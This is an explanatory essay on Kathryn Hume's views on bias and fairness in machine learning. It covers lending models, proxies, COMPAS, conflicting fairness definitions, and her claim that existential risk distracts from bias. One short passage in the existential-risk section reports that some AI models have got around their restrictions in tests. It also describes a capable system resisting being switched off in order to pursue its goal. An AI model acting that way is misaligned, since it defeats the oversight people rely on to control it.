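# Kathryn Hume on fairness and bias in deployed machine learning systems

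## Who Kathryn Hume is and what she has said on the subject

Kathryn Hume is a technology executive in Toronto who has spent about a decade helping large organisations use machine learning. A machine learning model is a program that finds patterns in past examples and uses them to predict or classify new cases. A deployed system is a model that a company has put into use, together with the product, staff and rules around it. Algorithmic bias is systematic error or disadvantage that a model's outputs impose on a group of people. For example, a lender's model is biased if it rejects good borrowers of one race more often than good borrowers of another, regardless of what the lender intended.

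Since about 2016, Hume has written and spoken about how companies should deal with fairness and bias in the machine learning systems they deploy. She has sold, managed and built AI products, and this experience explains much of what she notices and what she might miss.

### From comparative literature to banking

Hume took undergraduate degrees in comparative literature and mathematics at the University of Chicago, then a PhD in comparative literature at Stanford. Her dissertation dealt with 17th-century mathematics, philosophy and literature, especially habit, or repeated practice, as a way of producing knowledge. In a January 2019 interview published by her new employer, RBC Borealis (2019), she described the dissertation as an inadvertent history of supervised learning, in which people train a model on labelled examples (pictures marked "cat", say) until it can label new ones. She has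 admitted elsewhere that the parallel is loose. Her method as a historian of ideas carried over more directly. She had asked what Descartes or Newton thought they were doing, and left aside whether they were right. She says the same discipline helps her translate between machine learning researchers and bankers, who read different things and use words differently.

Her first relevant job was in compliance. RightsCon's *Kathryn Hume*, a conference biography, lists her as a principal consultant in the risk practice of the software company Intapp, where she worked on data privacy and security. She then joined Fast Forward Labs, a research firm that helped the data science teams of large companies apply new machine learning methods. The software company Cloudera later bought the firm. Most biographies call her its director of sales and marketing, but World Science Festival's *Kathryn Hume* lists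 her as its president. She next moved to Toronto to become vice president of product and strategy at integrate.ai, a startup selling AI software to large consumer businesses. At the same time, she was a venture partner at the investment firm ffVC, advising young AI companies and finding deals.

In January 2019 she joined Borealis AI (now RBC Borealis), the Royal Bank of Canada's machine learning research lab, as director of business development. She later ran the lab as interim head, and by December 2021 she was the bank's Vice President Digital Investments Technology. She became chief technology officer of Tangerine, another Canadian bank, in August 2025, according to The Org's directory entry *Kathryn Hume*. By 2026 she was at the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI research institute, where, according to the institute's *Kathryn Hume*, she leads the engineering team that helps Canadian companies,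 governments and health organisations put research into practice.

This history gave Hume an unusually wide view of how companies adopt AI. In an essay written at Fast Forward Labs and republished by TOPBOTS, a website on AI for business, she said she had seen the capabilities of over 100 large enterprises in two years. Few academic critics of algorithms could say the same. Her account is testimony rather than a survey, because the essay doesn't list the companies or give a method for comparing them. Firms that talk to a machine learning consultancy are also probably keener on the technology than most. Her time at the bank gave her a closer view of adoption, since she worked there with the people who had to get models approved and running.

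Hume's experience comes with a commercial interest. Fast Forward Labs and integrate.ai made their money when large companies decided to buy AI. BetaKit's *Kathryn Hume joins Borealis AI as director of business development* put integrate.ai's total funding at $50 million, $39 million of it from a single round a few months before she left. Her job at Borealis included raising the lab's "brand profile among key audiences", and she set out her approach to responsible AI (the industry's name for practices meant to keep AI products fair, private, secure and accountable) in an interview that was part of the announcement of her appointment. Someone in these jobs has a reason to present bias as a problem that a competent company can manage, and less reason to dwell on products that nobody should build. Her assurances about what companies can manage may be right, but they need outside support. Her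 accounts of what goes wrong inside companies are easier to accept without it, because they don't help sell anything.

### Her statements on bias and responsible AI

Hume's record on the subject consists of essays, a company white paper and interviews:

- In 2017 she published the essay just mentioned, on five distractions in public talk about AI, on her blog *Quam Proxime*. It ranks bias above rogue machines as a thing to worry about. The summary service getAbstract condensed it for executives as *5 Distractions that Cloud Our Thinking About AI*.
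- In October 2017 the *Harvard Business Review* ran an article on a neighbouring subject. There, Hume (2017), in *How to Spot a Machine Learning Opportunity*, argued that companies lack executives and non-technical staff who can recognise a use for AI, and that this shortage matters as much as the shortage of data scientists.
- On 23 March 2018 came *Ethical Algorithms* (2018), subtitled "Bias and Explainability in Machine Learning", which the journal of the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics lists as an essay. Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why a model gave a particular output.
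- Late in 2018 integrate.ai released the white paper "Responsible AI in Consumer Enterprise", by Hume and her team, which offers companies a framework for handling ethics, privacy and security as they apply machine learning.
- On 14 December 2018 she discussed the white paper on a technology podcast, in TWIML's *Operationalizing Ethical AI with Kathryn Hume* (2018). Her previous appearance on the programme, in 2017, had the title "Selling AI to the Enterprise".
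- Two interviews with Jon Prial, for the podcast of the investment firm Georgian, belong to the same period. One, Georgian's *Trust and the Data Scientist’s Dilemma with Kathryn Hume*, is about the white paper. The other is The Georgian Impact Podcast's *Bringing Ethics and Privacy to Machine Learning* (2019). The podcast's feed dates it to November 2019, but both episodes introduce Hume in her integrate.ai post, which she had left by mid-January of that year, so the conversations are almost certainly older.
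- On 16 December 2021 the machine learning podcast Gradient Dissent released *Kathryn Hume — Financial Models, ML, and 17th-Century Philosophy* (2021), in which she talked about credit models and fairness at the bank.

Nearly all of this material dates from 2017 to January 2019, when companies asking about AI ethics usually had in mind models that scored, ranked or recommended. She speaks as someone responsible for models at a large lender only in the 2021 interview, where she is more tentative than the titles of her earlier pieces suggest.

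### A lender's model, step by step

Lending illustrates the basic ideas well because Hume has worked on it and much fairness research uses it. In the Gradient Dissent interview, she listed questions a bank can use a model to answer: who should get a loan, how large it should be, how likely the borrower is to default (fail to repay), and when to call a borrower who has defaulted. She said her group had done no work on mortgage predictions but a lot on credit.

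Suppose a lender wants to predict default. It starts with training data, which records each past borrower's income, debts, and length of employment, and whether they repaid. A learning program searches these records for combinations of inputs that went with default. The resulting model takes a new applicant's details and returns a score, the estimated chance of default. Someone at the lender then chooses a threshold, which the data doesn't determine, and the lender flags everyone above it as a bad risk. The same model with a different threshold will refuse different people. The training data is also incomplete, because the lender doesn't know whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

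A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids certain kinds of discrimination. Leaving such attributes out of the model is an obvious precaution with limited effect. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out that in credit lending, a model trained without protected attributes can still produce disparities between groups through other variables, called proxies, that carry the same information. Postal codes are the textbook case, since in many cities they are strongly associated with race.

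Hume's own example, a model for business loans at the bank, is less obvious. The model did not take the owner's sex as an input, but it did take a code for the type of business, such as restaurant, retail or manufacturing. One of the codes was beauty and spas, and in Ontario a very high share of the owners of such businesses are women. Anything the model learned about those businesses therefore applied largely to women. She added that proxies "sneak up all of the time" and that whoever keeps digging keeps finding more. She did not give figures for the effect on women's loans, so it is unclear how much harm this proxy did.

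Some proxies are also good predictors, which makes them hard to give up. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), a legal article, discusses a German study of online shoppers' digital traces. Customers with paid email accounts defaulted least. Defaults were less common among customers whose email address included their name, and more common among those whose address included numbers or who shopped at later hours. None of these inputs is a protected attribute, and a lender could defend each as useful. It is harder to determine how much of that usefulness comes from standing in for, say, race or age.

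The article describes a statistical way to separate the two. The analyst fits the model with the protected attribute included, so that the model doesn't assign the attribute's effect to the other inputs. The analyst then sets the attribute's weight to zero and predicts from the remaining inputs. However, this often works properly only if the protected attribute is independent of the other inputs. A proxy is by definition not independent of it, so the method is least reliable in the cases where it is needed.

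Once the lender has a model, it has to count the model's mistakes. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 borrowers will default and 800 will repay. The model flags 240 people, of whom 120 go on to default and 120 would have repaid.

| | Flagged as a bad risk | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will default | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Will repay | 120 | 680 | 800 |

The 120 good borrowers the model flagged are false positives. The false positive rate is their share of everyone who would have repaid, which is 120 out of 800, or 15%. The 80 defaulters the model missed are false negatives, and the false negative rate is their share of all defaulters, which is 80 out of 200, or 40%. A stricter threshold flags more people, which generally lowers the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate.

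Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. The model in the table classifies 800 of 1,000 people correctly. A model that flagged nobody would also classify 800 correctly, but it would miss every defaulter. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) reports that a standard classifier, which weighted both kinds of error equally, missed every defaulter in a real set of consumer credit records (a false negative rate of 100%). Training that gave more weight to missed defaulters lowered the rate to about 64%.

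The two errors are weighted differently because a lender loses far more on a loan that goes bad than on a good customer it refuses. A false negative costs the lender money, while a false positive denies a creditworthy person a loan. A model tuned to the lender's losses therefore reflects the applicant's loss only to the extent that the lender also loses business. In the same experiment, the cost-adjusted classifier still showed a gap of about 0.13 between demographic groups on a measure that compares how the model treats people with the same true outcome.

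The last basic idea is the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome the model is predicting. In the table it is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Another group of the lender's customers might have a base rate of 10%. Base rates describe recorded outcomes but do not by themselves explain them, and the reasons for this difference could range from lower incomes in the first group to worse loan terms in the past. Real data often show such differences. In the records of American criminal defendants that Alexandra Chouldechova analysed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the rate of reoffending was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants.

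Not every author counts default as the "positive" outcome, so it helps to check which outcome a paper uses when going on to the research. The mortgage example in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) counts repayment on time. In its made-up data, 200 of 2,000 applicants in the disadvantaged group and 2,000 of 6,000 in the other group repaid on time, so the base rates are 10% and 33%. If failure to repay on time were the positive outcome, the same data would give base rates of 90% and 67%. The names of the errors would also swap, so a good borrower whom the lender refuses is a false positive in the table above and a false negative in the mortgage example.

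## Why Hume puts bias ahead of existential risk

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. In her 2017 essay on distractions, Hume treated talk of this risk as a diversion from the bias that companies already had to deal with in their models. Her reasoning depends partly on how she thinks bias arises, which she explained most plainly to a journalist in 2018.

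### How bias gets into a model

The Canadian magazine The Walrus quoted Hume in a 2018 article on AI bias, which survives in a reprint, VRROOM's *How We Made AI As Racist And Sexist As Humans*. She said that a statistical system's "aura of objectivity and authority" encourages people to expect unbiased decisions. She also said that the system has no intentions and picks up correlations, for example between gender and profession, but "doesn't know this is a sensitive issue". She described this ability to find correlations as the system's power, so what makes the system useful is hard to separate from what makes it harmful.

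Other researchers explain these remarks in more detail and describe two mechanisms, one of which is prejudice recorded in the data. The standard example is the word embedding, a table that gives each word a long list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an embedding built from Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each word. Subtracting one word's list from another's roughly measures how the two words differ. The difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", so a program can use arithmetic to complete "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen". The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

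The calculation does not distinguish the reasonable answer from the offensive one, which illustrates Hume's second point. To reduce the stereotypes, Bolukbasi and colleagues had to add their own distinction between words that refer to a gender by definition, such as "brother", and words that do not, such as "nurse". Their method then removed the gender association from "nurse" and kept it for "brother".

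The stereotype is also hard to find in the text. The phrase "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave out what they assume is obvious. Counting word pairs would therefore suggest that nurses are mostly men. The embedding still places "nurse" closer to women, because it learns from much wider patterns of use. Deleting a few offensive phrases from the training text would probably achieve little as a result.

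To illustrate the possible harm, the researchers imagined a search engine that uses the embedding to rank computer science students' web pages. If two pages were identical except that one belonged to John and the other to Mary, John's would rank higher. The researchers did not measure this effect in a working search engine.

The other mechanism is under-representation. Toniann Pitassi, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, explained it to The Walrus with a university whose applicants are 5% black. Training usually aims to make as few mistakes as possible overall, and mistakes about a small group barely affect the total. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, 50 of them from a minority, and compare two invented models:

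| | Errors among 950 majority applicants | Errors among 50 minority applicants | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 98% of the majority and 60% of the minority | 19 | 20 | 96.1% |
| Right on 96% of both groups | 38 | 2 | 96.0% |

The first model misclassifies 40% of minority applicants, yet its overall accuracy is higher because it makes one fewer error in total. A training process that optimizes only for overall accuracy will select it.

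Real products have shown the same pattern. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that identify a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's was 87.9% accurate overall and 99.7% accurate on light-skinned men, but it was wrong about nearly 35% of dark-skinned women. IBM then built a broader set of training photographs, and in its own test the error rate for dark-skinned women fell to 3.46%, according to VRROOM. Better data can evidently reduce errors caused by under-representation a lot. It would help less with the word embedding, because more news articles of the same kind would contain the same associations.

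Hume's description of the system as "just math" is accurate about the model, but it leaves out the people who set the model's goal. Someone decided to minimise total errors. A developer who also required similar error rates in both groups would have chosen the second model in the table, with no change to the data.

### The argument of the 2017 essay

Existential risk is the fourth of the five distractions in Hume's essay, which TOPBOTS republished. The others are the end of work, chatbots, universal basic income and legal personhood for machines.

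Hume argues that people believe AI is dangerous because technology changes so fast that they hand their judgment over to experts. If Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk all consider AI a threat to humanity, everyone else assumes they must know. She quotes Kant on the courage to use one's own understanding, and compares the public discussion of AI to medieval scholars settling questions by citing Aristotle. She also criticizes Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for writing on the subject, for what she calls his "chicken-little logic", the idea that we must prepare for the worst of all possible outcomes. She objects that this draws attention away from social harms that AI is already making worse. She likens these harms to the issues in older debates about affirmative action, in which some classes, races and identities get opportunities at the expense of others. As an alternative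 to Bostrom's approach, she recommends the movement for fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, whose members study how algorithms perpetuate and amplify existing biases and try to address the problem.

The first step is the weakest. It may well explain why many people worried about AI in 2017, but a belief that people hold for bad reasons can still be true. It also doesn't apply to Bostrom, who offered arguments that readers can check for themselves. getAbstract presented the five items to its readers as misconceptions, but the second step doesn't require the fear to be false. Even a real danger can be a "distraction" if it gets too much attention. The essay offers no evidence on whether this danger does take attention from bias.

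The third step is the most persuasive, because Hume could point to work already under way. She listed people at Google and Bloomberg, among others, and a new tool, FairML.

### What FairML measures

FairML tests models whose inner workings the tester can't see. An intern at Fast Forward Labs had developed it at MIT, and the company's blog post *FairML* (2017) introduced it shortly before Hume's essay appeared.

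The simplest way to learn how much a model relies on an input is to change that input and watch the output. If a model predicts income from age, occupation and education, the tester can change a person's age slightly and see how much the prediction changes. This works badly when the inputs are related. Few 16-year-olds have a PhD, so changing age alone produces unrealistic combinations, and the model can still get information about age from education.

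The solution from Adebayo and Kagal (2016), in *Iterative Orthogonal Feature Projection for Diagnosing Bias in Black-Box Models*, is to take out of every other input the part that moves in step with the input under test. If *s* is the column of data under test and *x* is another column, the adjusted column is:

x* = x − ((s · x) / (s · s)) s

Here s · x means multiplying the two columns entry by entry and adding up the results. Take four customers, and let *s* be +1 for the two men and −1 for the two women. Suppose the men's incomes are 3 and 1 above the average, in thousands of dollars, and the women's are 1 and 3 below it. Then s · x is 8 and s · s is 4, so the formula subtracts 2 from each man's figure and adds 2 to each woman's. The men are now at +1 and −1, and so are the women. The income gap within each sex is unchanged, but men and women now have the same average income.

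The tester removes the column for sex, adjusts all the others in this way, runs the model on the altered data and records how much its accuracy changes. A large change means the model was relying on sex, directly or through proxies. Repeating this for each input produces a ranking of how much the model relies on each one. The subtraction only catches straight-line relationships, so the method also adds transformed versions of the inputs, such as logarithms and powers.

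Adebayo and Kagal tried this on data from a major European bank, covering 400,000 customers and the credit limits the bank's model had given them. The model's dependence on gender was consistently low. Fast Forward Labs got a more worrying result with COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending whose fairness was disputed. A defendant's number of prior offences had the most influence on the score (0.36 on FairML's scale), and being African American came second (0.23).

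Hume described this as an examination of racial bias in sentencing algorithms, which slightly overstates what was tested. COMPAS is proprietary, so the intern tested a stand-in model fitted to the COMPAS scores and personal details that the news organisation ProPublica had collected for about 7,000 people. The post states this openly. Race could look important in the stand-in simply because it correlates with inputs that COMPAS used but the reporters didn't have.

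The tool has two more limits. It requires data on the protected attribute, so a bank that has never recorded the sex of its business borrowers would have to obtain it before testing for a proxy like Hume's beauty-and-spas code. FairML also measures how much a model relies on an input, not whom its errors affect. The first model in the applicants table could make its 20 errors about minority applicants without relying on group membership.

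### The case for attending to both

The best argument against Hume's ranking starts from the fact that a machine learning system pursues the goal its developers wrote down, which may differ from the one they had in mind. A system capable enough to plan could pursue the wrong goal in ways people can't easily stop, since being switched off would prevent it from succeeding. Hume's account of bias contains a small version of this problem. Developers who want good admissions decisions train a model to minimize total errors and get one that fails the minority. People who worry about existential risk expect this mismatch to become more dangerous as systems become more capable.

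The argument also does not require a machine that outthinks humanity. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that AI could become a source of existential risk without reaching human level. It concludes that because experts disagree about timing but mostly expect human-level AI this century, it is prudent to direct some research attention to the risks now. This modest precaution leaves plenty of room for work on bias.

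Experts other than Gates, Hawking and Musk also worry about existential risk. In a survey published in 2018, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These people build the systems, so their views are some evidence, though Hume could fairly object that citing them is an appeal to authority.

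The larger change since 2017 is in the systems themselves. When Hume wrote, the argument concerned machines nobody had built. By late 2026, AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, and developers test them for behaviour predicted in the argument, such as getting around their restrictions. Some models have done so in tests. The concern therefore no longer rests on thought experiments alone, though these results don't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

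Hume may well have changed her mind too. Even in 2017 she held some of her views on advanced AI loosely, and wrote that she was open to persuasion on whether a machine could become self-aware. The essay is her only known clear statement on existential risk. Her December 2021 interview with Gradient Dissent includes about three minutes on "sentient AI", but whether a machine can feel is a separate question from whether it can endanger people.

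### Testing the distraction claim

Hume's complaint became much more common after ChatGPT's release. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Some AI researchers agree. One expert, asked about the top misconception in this area for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), answered that the pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically. Another thought the biggest risk was people ruling out catastrophe.

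The most direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

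The headlines about catastrophe raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, a category that included bias, misinformation and job losses. In every group of the third and largest study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

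One result gave Hume's view some support. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their figures, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the third study, which had a larger sample, found no such drop. A single borderline result among many tests is weak evidence, particularly when a larger study doesn't reproduce it.

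These experiments count against the idea that reading about extinction makes ordinary people care less about bias. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because a survey respondent can rate both dangers highly, while a regulator or research funder has a fixed budget and must choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, makes a similar distinction. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, and it treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question.

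Hume was writing mainly for companies. She said executives at large firms were only just grasping the financial potential of AI and that ethics was "not their first concern", though she expected fear for their reputations to change that eventually. If she was right, a company that neglected bias in 2017 was probably thinking about revenue, and less talk of extinction would have made little difference to it.

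## When definitions of fairness conflict

A company that wants to act on bias first has to decide what it counts as fair. In the 2021 interview with Gradient Dissent, Hume said there were 21 technical interpretations of fairness when she last checked. Some of these conflict for almost any realistic model, so a lender that meets one will usually fail another.

### Three definitions

The formulas below describe a lender that flags likely defaulters in two groups, A and B. The vertical bar means "given that".

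Demographic parity requires the model to flag both groups at the same rate:

P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B)

This definition does not depend on whether people would have repaid. Dalhousie University's *Algorithmic bias & fairness frames*, from a 2026 course, recommends it when the opportunity itself should be spread equally, such as the chance to see a job advertisement, or when past discrimination caused the difference in base rates.

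Predictive parity requires a flag to be correct equally often in both groups. Statisticians call the share of flags that are correct the positive predictive value, or PPV:

P(defaults | flagged, A) = P(defaults | flagged, B)

Equal error rates, also called equalized odds, require the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate:

P(flagged | repays, A) = P(flagged | repays, B)

P(not flagged | defaults, A) = P(not flagged | defaults, B)

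Predictive parity and equal false positive rates sound alike, but the denominator for predictive parity is everyone the lender flagged, while the denominator for the false positive rate is everyone who repaid.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known clash between these definitions concerns COMPAS, the reoffending tool that FairML's developer studied. In 2016 ProPublica reported that it was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They treated a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a flag, then searched public records for a new arrest within two years. Their counts give these results:

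| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The first row shows the main finding. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not to be scored as risky. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black defendants who did to avoid that score.

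Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, later renamed Equivant, rejected the charge. Its *Response to ProPublica* argues that the reporters chose statistics that ignored the two groups' different base rates, and that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. The bottom row of the table supports the claim of equal accuracy, since a flag was right about equally often whatever the defendant's race. A judge could therefore read a flag in roughly the same way for everyone.

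The choice of denominator changes which group seems worse off. The 805 wrongly flagged black defendants were 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, but 37% of the black defendants who were flagged. For white defendants, the figures are 23% and 41%. The two denominators are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's otherwise useful *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate with the wrong one, which would reverse ProPublica's finding.

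Both sides also counted new arrests, which are an imperfect sign of new crimes, so uneven policing would distort their figures. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had made a mistake in building their two-year data set, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding holds. But the mistake had made COMPAS look better than it was by inflating the share of its flags that were correct (PPV). Combining the corrected base rate with ProPublica's overall error rates lowers the PPV from 61% to about 52%.

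### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova's 2017 paper, which supplied the reoffending rates given earlier, contains an identity that links the disputed numbers. With *p* for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting. The model correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of the defaulters, so correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one, so multiplying by that ratio gives the wrong flags as a share of the group. The false positive rate is the share of repayers who are wrongly flagged, so the last step is to divide by 1 − p. The identity doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies equally to a human loan officer.

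In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 loan applicants have default rates of 50% and 20%. In each group, a model flags 60% of the defaulters, and 80% of the applicants it flags go on to default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Good borrowers flagged | 75 | 30 |
| Share of applicants flagged | 37.5% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 75 of 500 (15%) | 30 of 800 (3.75%) |

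The model is equally reliable in both groups by the lender's standards, but a good borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in the other group. The model also fails demographic parity.

The lender can equalise the false positive rates, but doing so involves a tradeoff. If it raises group B's rate to 15% and still catches 60% of defaulters, it refuses 120 good borrowers there instead of 30, and only half of its flags in group B are correct. Nobody in group A benefits from the 90 extra refusals.

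Lowering group A's rate to 3.75% would help good borrowers there. But if 80% of flags must still be correct, then by the identity, the lender can catch only 15% of group A's defaulters, or 75 people instead of 300. Achieving demographic parity by flagging 37.5% of group B would mean 375 flags in a group with 200 defaulters, so even a perfect ranking of applicants would leave 175 good borrowers flagged.

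The identity also shows that different base rates explain much of the COMPAS gap, but not all of it. All else equal, base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. Most of the remainder arises because the tool flagged 72% of black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones. Its flags were slightly more reliable for black defendants, which offset part of that effect.

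The identity doesn't explain another of ProPublica's findings. After adjusting for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, the reporters found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. Northpointe said the reporters' regression models were misspecified, and the arithmetic of error rates can't show whether they were.

### How general the conflict is

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 for tools that give each person a probability. Suppose the scores are calibrated in both groups, which means that of the people who score 30%, 30% default, and so on for every score. Suppose also that defaulters have the same average score, *y*, in both groups, and that people who repay have the same average score, *x*. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate:

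p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

With a base rate of 50% this simplifies to y + x = 1, and with a base rate of 20% it simplifies to y + 4x = 1. Both can be true only if x is 0 and y is 1. Every good borrower then scores 0% and every defaulter 100%, so the predictions are perfect. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and imperfect scores could satisfy both.

Equal base rates and perfect prediction are therefore the two exceptions. For yes-or-no flags, the second exception is slightly wider, because the false positive rate is zero in both groups if no flag is wrong, even if the model misses some defaulters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most real tools make mistakes and base rates often differ, so the conflict is common. Its size varies, though. If the base rates in the loan example were 20% and 22%, the false positive rates would be 3.75% and 4.2%,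 and few people would argue over the difference.

### What Hume says about choosing

Hume's accessible writing and interviews do not work through this conflict. According to its abstract, her March 2018 talk in the University of Toronto Centre for Ethics' *Ethics of AI in Context* (2018) would cover technical solutions that "reduce bias and promote fairness". The abstract mentions a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but none between different kinds of fairness.

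Hume came closest to addressing this conflict in the Gradient Dissent interview, when the host asked how she would define fairness. She distinguished group fairness, which compares error rates between, say, black and white customers, from individual fairness, under which two people with similar features get the same $5,000 loan. She said the bank runs many fairness tests before it deploys a model and had built a tool for individual fairness, but she did not know whether it preferred one approach to the other. She thought deciding what to calibrate as fair still involved "a decent amount of subjective interpretation."

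Those two approaches can conflict as well. To equalise error rates, a lender may need a different threshold for each group, and then two applicants with the same score can get different answers. A tutorial from RBC Borealis, the lab Hume ran, gives an example in which no pair of thresholds equalises both error rates. Adding random noise to the scores of the group the model predicts better would equalise them, but that group would then get worse decisions, and two identical members may get different decisions. The tutorial names no author and doesn't advocate any of the definitions it compares.

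Individual fairness also requires someone to decide which features make two applicants similar. If the type of business counts, a spa owner and a restaurant owner are not similar, and the model with Hume's beauty-and-spas code could satisfy individual fairness while still putting women at a disadvantage.

Hume was right about subjective interpretation, and the mathematics provides a stronger reason than she gave. A bank cannot determine by testing which definition to use. This supports her view that managers have to make such choices, but it also makes their job harder than her remarks suggest, because they are deciding who will bear the model's mistakes. In the loan example, one decision denies loans to 90 good borrowers. Despite her position, Hume did not know which approach the bank favoured. This suggests how easily such a decision can end up with a specialist team, though who ought to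 make it is a separate question.

### Building the choice into the model

The computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who wrote *The Ethical Algorithm*, want developers to pick a definition of fairness and enforce it in the code. Kearns argued for this in Carnegie Council's *Designing an Ethical Algorithm, with Michael Kearns* (2019). He considers choosing the definition the hard part and thinks changing the code to enforce it is often fairly straightforward.

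The RBC Borealis tutorial describes one such constraint, which Zafar and colleagues proposed in 2015. Training still minimises total error, but subject to a limit:

−t ≤ (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − ḡ) dᵢ ≤ t

Here *n* is the number of applicants, gᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on applicant *i*'s group, and ḡ is the average of the gᵢ. The distance dᵢ measures how far the applicant falls on the approving side of the model's cut-off, and is negative for a refusal. If *t* is zero, the average distance must be the same in both groups, which tends to bring their approval rates closer but does not guarantee that they match. A larger *t* allows a larger gap between the averages, so the developer has to choose a tolerance as well as a definition of fairness.

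Defining fairness for an algorithm forces people to be precise, and Kearns said this often exposes flaws in their vague thinking about it. A lender can also correct one central model more easily than hundreds of loan officers. But Kearns conceded that most definitions of fairness are "received wisdom" from researchers, and that the field lacks survey data on what other people consider fair.

### Treating the choice as a value judgement

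Others see the choice as a matter of values, which the organisation and the people affected have to weigh. In a finance lecture, Osterrieder (2025) calls it "political, not technical". He says demographic parity prioritises outcomes, equalized odds accuracy, and calibration consistency.

Philosophers have tried to narrow down the definitions of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the principle of treating like cases alike doesn't help much, because people can be alike in their scores or in what they go on to do. Brian Hedden argues that fairness requires calibration, because otherwise the same score would be different evidence for different groups. Lily Hu replied in 2025 that a score calibrated for black and white people will still be miscalibrated for some other grouping of the same people, unless it is perfectly accurate.

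Also in 2025, Babic and Johnson King proposed comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, as a sign of whether the decision-maker cares equally about both groups. Their measure distinguishes two cases that look similar on false positive rates alone. In the loan example, the ratio is 75 to 200 in group A and 30 to 80 in group B, or 0.375 in both. For COMPAS, it is about 1.5 for black defendants and 0.76 for white defendants. Babic and Johnson King treat such a difference only as prima facie evidence of unfairness, which seems sensible because applying a single cut-off to groups with different levels of risk can produce it.

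A lender has a commercial reason to prefer predictive parity, because it wants reliable flags. A good borrower in group A has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Calling the choice political is accurate, but it doesn't help a manager decide whose values should prevail.

People can sometimes act without agreeing on what is fair. *A broader view of discrimination*, a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, discusses a study of Uber drivers in which women earned 7% less per active hour than men. The study attributed the gap to differences in where people drove, their experience and their speed, and did not regard any of these as discrimination. The chapter argues that all three could plausibly count as discrimination. Either way, Uber could warn drivers who speed and make harassment easier to report.

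### Narayanan's objection

Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, has since moved further from the fairness debate, arguing in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap, he argues, people could still object to COMPAS on the ground that the state should not jail anyone for a crime it merely predicts.

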